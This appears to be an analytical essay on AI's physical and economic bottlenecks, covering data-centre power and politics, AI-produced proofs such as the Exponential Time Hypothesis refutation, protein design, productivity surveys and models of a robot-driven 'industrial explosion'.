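In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that if the American government pooled the country's AI chips and spent as freely as it had on Apollo, it could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic, by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023.

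They assumed annual spending of 0.8 per cent of GDP, NASA's share at its peak, or $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth of this for things other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing every year and that the chips would achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A 100-day training run would then use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second method, which extrapolated Nvidia's sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

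Berg and Ho calculated that those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which the government could direct to the project using emergency powers. They concluded that power would not be a tighter limit than chips for some time.

Company spending has since far exceeded the assumed amount, without a national project. The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to a Heatmap News report summarised in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The assumed number of chips also looks attainable, since 15 million had been delivered worldwide by late 2025.

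The power estimate looks too low. Abilene needs 824 megawatts for the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, so 27 million at the same efficiency would need about 22 gigawatts. Much of the difference arises because Berg and Ho included the 40 per cent utilisation in their calculation of power. Without it, their figure would be 18.5 gigawatts. Chips running below their maximum speed still draw a lot of electricity while they wait for data, and builders have to supply enough power for the peak. Newer chips will be more efficient than Abilene's, but the project would probably still need more than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas capacity.

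No single site comes close to matching the national project's run. In 100 days, at the same utilisation, Abilene could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one twenty-ninth as much. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, at about 1,037 megawatts. The largest one planned, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Growth will therefore slow unless someone soon starts a bigger site and finishes it quickly.

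A national project could spread one training run over many sites, which would make it easier to supply enough power. It would still have to take the chips away from competing companies and their customers. Berg and Ho assumed ample political support for this, but said explicitly that they were not predicting it.

### Who has to agree

Public opinion turned against data centres as they spread. In a Heatmap poll in August 2026, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been evenly split. Heatmap counted at least $260 billion of projects cancelled in 2026 after sustained local opposition, half of that from July to September. About half of the projects that met such opposition during the year were cancelled.

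These sums are hard to compare with the $800 billion of spending because a cancelled project would have spread its costs over several years, and its developer may build elsewhere. Other counts also differ. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter, but its figure for the second quarter was $68 billion. Still, opposition clearly affects a substantial part of planned construction.

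People object to data centres' noise, water use and the loss of farmland, but electricity bills have become one of the main complaints. Yury Dvorkin, lead author of the Johns Hopkins study, says one reason is that utilities have to bid for scarce transformers against data-centre developers who will pay extra for speed, and that utilities pass the cost on to their customers. But large users can also lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, claims that payments from Meta will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

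Texas shows how quickly government policy on data centres can change. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". In June 2026 he ordered regulators to make data centres pay for the grid equipment they need, and in August he stopped new ones from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. Developers with their own power plants could still go ahead, so in September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres too, as The Texas Tribune's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) reports.

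Governor Abbott's August order had less effect than its wording suggested. It threatened to delay about 300 large data centres but left out many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that two campaign groups found that state regulators took 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott announced a moratorium.

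Abbott lost the election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had proposed a temporary ban on building data centres. In Georgia, another large market, the winning candidate for governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, promised an immediate pause. Texas accounts for 25 to 30 per cent of the capacity that companies expect to open by 2030, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. One investment adviser thinks Hinojosa's victory could delay 13 gigawatts of capacity, about sixteen times that of Abilene. An analyst at Franklin Templeton, an asset manager, also expects a slowdown, but probably not a large one.

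On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that the most common approach was to cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, a quarter of what a single building at Abilene needs. Many states protect projects that already have approval, so the measures will mostly affect data centres that would have opened several years from now.

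Governments also decide who may buy the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Effective controls would produce such a gap, but one site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, and Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without the controls.

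### Getting more from the same buildings

Developers need none of these permissions to improve the software. An AI model's ability depends on how much computing its developers use and how efficiently they use it. If researchers find a training method that needs half as many operations for the same result, every existing data centre can do the work of two. If they managed this once a year for three years, a site like Abilene could train a model that would previously have needed eight such sites. This is a redesign saving, and a company can copy the new method to all its data centres in an afternoon.

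Some of these savings come from simpler arithmetic. Berg and Ho double the amount of computing in their first estimate because chips can work with 8-bit numbers instead of more precise 16-bit ones. Other savings come from the model's structure. In a mixture of experts, each word passes through only a few parts of the network, so the model can be very large without running the whole network for each word.

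Better chips also provide more computing from the same power supply. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, while its power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that computing per watt doubles about every two years. A company can therefore add computing capacity to an old building by buying new chips, without asking for another grid connection.

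Research on algorithms needs computing power too, because methods that work in a small model may fail in a large one. Berg and Ho warn that the test runs developers perform before a big training run take time even when chips are plentiful. If construction stopped, researchers would have to share a nearly fixed supply of computing power with paying users.

So far, companies have used greater efficiency to train larger models and serve more people, much as Gustafson's colleagues used their bigger computer to run bigger simulations. Companies have also kept ordering new data centres. If moratoria or a shortage of electrical transformers delayed these, AI models could keep improving for some time in existing data centres.

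## AI's effects so far in mathematics, laboratories and the economy

By late 2026 the models running in these data centres had settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but most people's lives had changed much less. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, thinks it is increasingly clear that machines are smarter than people. But he says people still commute and get paid as before, AI has not disrupted employment much, and productivity growth is decent but unremarkable. Slightly more people work in long-distance trucking than a decade ago.

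### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists use a puzzle called 3-SAT to study how hard problems can be. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes it as a row of n on/off switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on. The task is to find out whether any combination of settings obeys every rule. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

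In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that even the best possible method would need time that grows like 2^(δn), for some fixed δ greater than zero. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If it is true, a better method might reduce δ, but each extra switch would still multiply the work by a constant factor.

An unreleased OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis on 16 October 2026. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). A model at Anthropic reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

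2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant factor. The exponent is n multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. It shrinks extremely slowly, but that is enough to make the hypothesis false.

The human work took longer than the computer's check. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before the company released it on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. By 30 October researchers had also proposed replacement hypotheses and worked out some consequences for the theory of machine learning.

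Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In November Brunner and colleagues showed that many of those papers' results still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. For one version of 3-SAT, for example, ETH had ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the square root of n. The weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent that is any power of n below one half, such as n^0.49.

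The slowest step in these weeks was people's understanding of the result, and nobody had to wait for a delivery, a permit or an experiment. Impagliazzo, whom OpenAI asked to help review the result, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that AI now seemed likely to do most of the solving while people verified and explained, at least until it improved further.

Mathematics also suits AI because developers can speed up work on a problem by running many copies of a model at once, whereas a vaccine developer can't shorten a trial this way. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The agents needed about 88 hours, according to The Next Web. A single agent would have to run for a hundred years to match their combined hours.

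The work can also be cheap. OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for a decade. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so the cost per solution could be much higher. Some weeks before the ETH announcement, OpenAI had released more than 700 pages of solutions and partial progress on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to write a machine-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that an internal version of Claude later proved a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant.

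### A faster algorithm that nobody can use

The new 3-SAT algorithms are faster only on extremely large problems. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. A general 3-SAT problem would need 2 to the power of about 2 trillion switches. Majdoddin's improvements reduced that power to 8.6 billion. In an easier case, with as many rules as switches, they lowered the threshold from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶, which is still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

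Better engineering is unlikely to close this gap. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can provide a gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, so a useful method would need a different idea. OpenAI said practical improvements would need "significant further research", according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. His colleague Ryan Williams of MIT is more hopeful and thinks the result opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing.

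The refutation is therefore a poor example of a physical bottleneck, because it is not yet a useful invention that factories or regulators are holding back. An economist who counted solved conjectures would overestimate how much technology was waiting to spread.

### Proteins, drugs and automated laboratories

Protein designers have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to chosen target molecules, as many medicines do. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

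The other 89 per cent failed, and nobody could know which ones until a laboratory had made and measured the proteins. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of an earlier protein model that scores computed without laboratory tests are often of limited value.

Better design reduces the number of candidates a laboratory has to test. At a success rate of 11 per cent, it has to test nine designs on average to find one that binds, compared with a hundred at 1 per cent. However, better design doesn't shorten the time needed to make and test each batch.

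OpenAI's result was new in showing that a general-purpose model could do much of a specialist program's work. Its success rate was not a record. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa et al., 2025) had reported rates of 10 to 100 per cent for a specialised program, depending on the target, though differences in targets and tests make the figures hard to compare.

A protein that binds to its target still needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best-documented cases of a drug that AI helped to discover from the beginning. AI software suggested both the target in the body and the molecule. The developer, Insilico Medicine, says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety studies. Human trials began in earnest in early 2022, and in mid-2025 Xu and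 colleagues published the results of a second-phase trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so a larger trial would have to confirm it.

Another drug has gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced successful phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Its discoverers used physics simulations together with machine learning, so whether AI designed it is partly a matter of definition. Both drugs had to go through the usual phases of testing, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

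Robots can take over some laboratory work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument examined the products. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. The software had misread some of the X-ray patterns, and some of the compounds were already known.

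The A-Lab's robots worked day and night, which saved labour and some waiting time. The lab fell short because its software's judgement was poor, so better AI would have helped a great deal. But the furnaces would still have taken just as long to heat each sample.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that new products always need a long series of prototypes that fail and lead to design changes. He thinks no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects will behave in the real world. The Apollo programme is evidence for his view, because the designers of its unstable engines had to learn from real firings. But he overstates this. Engineers already use simulation to avoid building many prototypes, and the protein results suggest that AI can reduce the number of failures even when it can't predict each one.

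### Freelance projects and firms

Much paid work takes place entirely on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how well AI agents can do it. It consists of 240 projects for which clients had paid freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Judges count an AI agent as successful on a project if its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

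In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

To see what such a change might mean for a business, suppose it gives every project to an AI agent, spends a tenth of the usual labour checking each result, and pays a freelancer to redo every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, checking takes 10 per cent of the original labour and redoing failures takes 97.5 per cent. The total is 107.5 per cent, so using AI wastes time. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, the total falls to 68.7 per cent, and the same amount of labour can finish almost 1.5 times as many projects. The real gain could be larger, because people can often repair a failed attempt, or smaller if checking takes longer.

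Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, though average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

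The survey came out in February 2026, when agents were much weaker than they were by November. It shows that adoption alone does not raise productivity, but it can't show what firms would gain from the later models.

### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's general explanation for such delays is that a technology affects society in stages, which they call invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides, large language models are the invention, and a program that helps people write code is an innovation, meaning a product built on the invention. Diffusion begins when individuals use the program to make simple apps, and continues as people change their habits to take advantage of it, perhaps by having software made for each person.

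Faster invention does not necessarily speed up the other stages. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century often put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot but leaves its fees, training and responsibilities unchanged may also gain little at first.

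Narayanan and Kapoor expect especially long delays where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also argue that an AI's exam results are a poor guide to its usefulness at work. The Remote Labor Index partly meets this objection because its projects are real jobs with real standards, but it leaves out negotiating with the client, taking legal responsibility and fitting the result into a larger organisation.

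OpenAI agrees at least that a correct idea can take years to become a product or a treatment. Fukuyama goes further, saying that more intelligence often would not help at all. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know how to build a municipal water system. He says the obstacles are residents who do not want to pay more for water, employees who fear for their jobs, shopkeepers who do not want their streets dug up, and a finance minister with other priorities. In some cities, he adds, armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices and will defend their business.

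This is a good argument about water systems, but it doesn't show how much of the world's economic growth depends on such disputes. Fukuyama also argues that the planet lacks the resources to give eight billion people an American standard of living. That is true only if people keep using as much land, water and energy for each unit of output. Western analysts wrongly made a similar assumption about Soviet uranium before 1949.

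Some writers attribute AI's limited effects to the limits of intelligence itself rather than to the world around it. Noah Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing changes little. The writer Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones. He expects AI to do very well in mathematics and coding, and much less well with complex systems, where someone has to gather new observations. The record up to late 2026 fits Sosin's view fairly well, but it fits Chollet's less well, at least in mathematics, where AI has outperformed the best specialists on problems they had studied for their whole careers.

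### The weak-link model

Economists can express the idea of a physical bottleneck in a single formula. Let Y be output, A the cognitive input (thinking by people and machines) and K the physical input (machines, materials and manual labour). Suppose that

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/K)

If A and K are both 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1 and A grows without limit, 0.5/A falls to zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited thinking only doubles output. With K fixed at 1, the formula is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. Economists call the model weak-link because the scarcer input determines most of the result.

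In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) use a similar model, dividing the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. If each sector needs the other's output, extra intelligence adds less and less, just as a better brain did for Kording's baseball player.

The ceiling depends entirely on how well one input can replace the other. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example with a different formula:

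Y = A^0.5 × K^0.5

Here a hundredfold increase in A raises output tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold. The gains still diminish, but output has no upper limit.

Both formulas belong to a family that economists describe by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms increase the ratio of thinking to physical inputs by σ per cent. The weak-link formula has a σ of 0.5 and Bara's has a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, the ceiling on output is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows output when K stays at 1.

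| Cognitive input (A) | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 0.5 (weak link) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 (Bara's example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 1,000 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 16 | No limit |

Increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 2 to 16, so a modest disagreement about substitution leads to very different forecasts. The right value also varies between industries. Thought can't replace bricks entirely, but an engineer who finds a stronger shape for a wall may substitute design work for some of them. The gas centrifuge is an extreme case of this kind of substitution. Such inventions take time, so σ is probably higher over decades than over a single year.

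Economists could in principle learn which formula is more accurate by measuring the share of total income spent on thinking. A tenfold increase in A reduces that share from 50 per cent to 9 per cent under the weak-link formula but leaves it at 50 per cent under Bara's. Rapidly rising spending on AI does not settle the question, because some of it replaces the salaries of people who do the same thinking. Economists would need to count spending on human and machine thinking together.

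Fukuyama's water example suggests a third input, cooperation. If cooperation had the same weight as thinking and machinery in a weak-link formula, making the other two unlimited would only triple output.

### Why the delay might be short

Change that starts slowly may speed up later. The business in the earlier calculation gains from using an agent only if it succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time. Its output would show no gain for years while AI improved, then rise quickly once agents passed that break-even point. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agents passed 10 per cent at some time between October 2025 and November 2026. Statistics from those months can't yet show whether AI's effects are permanently limited or only delayed.

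AI may also shorten the delay by adopting new tools itself. The owner of a steam-powered factory had to retrain people and rebuild workshops, but an AI agent can read a new tool's manual in seconds, and every copy of the agent can then use the tool. Something like this happened in mathematics. Majdoddin's long paper on the 3-SAT algorithm is dated four days after the announcement. Anthropic's models searched the literature, developed the proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text, while Majdoddin chose the questions and decided on every statement. Brunner and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help with their paper too.

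That speed depended on the work being public and harmless. An AI agent at a hospital or a bank needs access to private records and permission to act, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes. A new company built around AI could avoid the habits of its older competitors, but it would still need a licence and customers.

AI could also raise physical output without being more intelligent than people. Smith's example is tacit knowledge. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody fully knows how Zeiss makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another, have developed similar skills over four decades.

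Smith suggests that a lagging refiner could put sensors in its plant and cameras and gloves on its workers. An AI could then study everything they did, propose many small experiments and keep the changes that worked. He imagines firms improving their processes five times faster than they do now. He gives no evidence that any refinery has done this, and the workers would have to agree to let their employer record the skills that make them valuable. But the idea is plausible, because AI can handle large amounts of data and each experiment is small.

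The most important objection to the weak-link model is that K can grow too. If A and K both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold under either formula. Smith stresses that AI is a form of capital, so people can build more of it by investing, whereas the number of human minds depends on birth rates. He says the same of robots, which better batteries have made more practical.

Bara's example shows how uncertain the timing is. He assumes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and that the world's computing grows by 22 per cent a year. On those assumptions, AI can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But the example uses 10²² operations as the world's AI computing for a whole year, while his introduction gives about that number per second, which is roughly 31.5 million times as much. With that correction, there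 would already be enough computing for the cognitive work, and enough for the physical work in about six years. Neither estimate for the physical work is a useful forecast, because the model counts only the computing required and leaves out the arms, motors and batteries.

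## How fast robots could build an industrial economy

Computing power alone can't do physical work, but factories can make arms, motors and batteries for robots. If robots did all the work in those factories, they could build more robots and more factories without waiting for people to grow up and learn a trade. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, call this kind of very fast physical growth an "industrial explosion" (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025). They expect it to start after AI has taken over much of the thinking, and to be slower at first than that earlier change. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as they have trained it, but a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to make millions of robots.

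They divide the growth into three stages. First AI systems direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally extremely small machines build almost anything that physics allows. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

### Ten times as much from human workers

In AI-directed human labour, people do physical work under detailed instructions from AI. As in Noah Smith's idea for refineries, workers would wear cameras and other sensors, and AI would use the recordings to improve production. It could also advise each worker during the job and coordinate many crews on a large project. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin early.

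Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average workers match the best | 2 | Studies of variation within firms, where the best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Average firms match the best | 3 | Studies that imply 1.7 to 3.7 times the average for top firms |
| Office workers move to manual work | 2 | Their own guess |

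The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. Their online forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

The multiplication probably counts some gains twice. A top firm is productive partly because it has good workers, so bringing every worker up to the best standard would already deliver some of the factor of 3. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a much smaller allowance for management in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). American statistics show that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps, because the rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. That would raise output by 15 to 20 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for a factor of 3.

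The new manual workers would also need tools. Suppose better management triples a firm's output from the same inputs, and the other two factors quadruple effective labour, while the stock of machines stays the same. In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, quadrupling labour multiplies output by only 1.6. Together with the tripling from management, this raises output by a factor of just under 5.

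The gain could also be larger than Davidson and Hadshar think. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader relays an objection from the researcher David Manheim that the best workers may be many times better than the average. Todd replied that studies normally find a bell curve, with few extreme differences. But one study in the note's appendix puts the value of the very best workers at 25 times the median, which supports Manheim. Such differences seem less likely in bricklaying, where everyone has similar physical limits, than in sales.

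A tenfold gain in output per worker across all physical work would far exceed the 2.8-fold rise in American aircraft factories during World War II, though wartime managers could not watch every worker at once, as AI might.

### Robots that build robots

People can work only so efficiently, so any further growth in the second stage has to come from machines. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this growth by how long the number of robots takes to double. The number of robots in the world's factories most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots able to do all physical work, directed by plentiful AI, could double in number in about one year using existing manufacturing technology.

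They reach this figure in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they had. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make the doubling two to four times as fast. After allowing a little for the time it takes to build a factory, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

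The second method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night with the skill of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes that manufacturers can use existing factories. Rapid growth would require new ones, built much faster than usual and paid off within a year or two instead of ten. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would also do the design and management cheaply.

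The two methods share assumptions about how productive machines could become with AI, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The appendix also concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", which doesn't quite match the main text.

### A formula for the fastest growth

Binder's calculation also starts by comparing output with capital, but it covers the whole economy and subtracts wear. It is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that makes a single good, used as both a material and a machine.

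Suppose the economy makes one unit of this good a year. Production uses up a units as inputs, such as steel and electricity, which leaves 1 − a. It also requires b units of capital, meaning machines and buildings. A fraction d of the capital wears out each year, so replacing it takes another bd units. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 1 − a − bd units all become new capital. Dividing them by the existing capital gives the growth rate:

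g = (1 − a − bd) / b = (1 − a)/b − d

If a is 0.45, b is 1 and d is 0.08, then g is 0.55 − 0.08, or 0.47 a year. A quantity that grows continuously at rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, so this economy doubles in about 1.5 years. Davidson and Hadshar's 48 cents is an estimate of the first term, (1 − a)/b, before subtracting wear.

The formula also suggests why real economies grow so much more slowly. If people consume four fifths of what remains after inputs, the first term falls from 0.55 to 0.11 and g falls to 0.03, an ordinary 3 per cent a year. Binder notes that Americans do consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more would not help today because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories, an obstacle that robots would remove.

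In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Binder applies the same reasoning to 398 American industries. Government input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other one, and companion tables record its buildings and equipment. The formula becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. A contains the inputs needed for each dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that satisfies such an equation. The solution also gives the one mix of industries in which all of them can grow at that rate together. It is very different from the present American economy. Machinery makes up 17 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent, and construction almost 20 per cent instead of 5.

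The method has a good record for shorter forecasts. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy changed far less in those five years than it would have to in Binder's model.

### Adding robots, mining, delays and consumption

Binder begins with free labour, then adds one cost at a time, so each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times, in years, for three ways of running the plants. "Emergency" means round-the-clock staffing, as in a war, with normal pauses for maintenance. The last column assumes no pauses.

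| Costs included | Plants used as now | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots add little because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced people at $30 an hour around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Robots would make up only 1.4 per cent of the economy's output and data centres 0.5 per cent. In a later summary Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly. His figures in Part 1 suggest it would, because at present levels of plant use such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. That is a large difference, although growth would still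 be extremely fast.

Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so poorer ores hardly slow growth in the model. Energy matters more, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. In the third row, mining and drilling need twice as much capital, which Binder says also covers the switch to renewable power. This looks optimistic, because that row gives a doubling time of 1.0 years with emergency staffing and no construction delays, but when Binder models an economy running entirely on solar power and batteries, he gets about 1.5 years. Even that case includes only four hours of storage, which is too little to run a steelworks overnight.

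Construction delays become more expensive as growth speeds up. If output takes T years to become working capital, the capital that starts work today came from the smaller economy of T years ago. In a one-good economy that would grow at rate r with no delay, the actual rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

If r is 0.79 and the delay is half a year, g is about 0.59. If better methods doubled r to 1.58, g would rise only to 0.97. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. The first building at OpenAI's site in Abilene took 16 months, but Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days.

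Consumption has the largest effect because people could choose almost any amount of it. For the last row, Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people reinvest about half of the output that could go into growth. He suspects that competition between countries and companies would push the share higher. If two countries started with equal production and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years.

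### The first doubling

These doubling times describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) calculates how long the American economy would take to reach that mix if robots and AI could suddenly do every job. In the calculation, each industry can grow only as fast as its existing plants and its suppliers allow, and consumption never falls below its present level.

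Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to become productive, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. With 30 per cent reinvestment and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

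Scrapping unneeded buildings hardly helps, because much of the surplus capital is housing, which people live in and which is no use for making steel. The transition also doesn't depend on a huge initial investment. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of GDP into automated industry each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent. The difference is only about seven years because the automated factories reinvest everything they produce.

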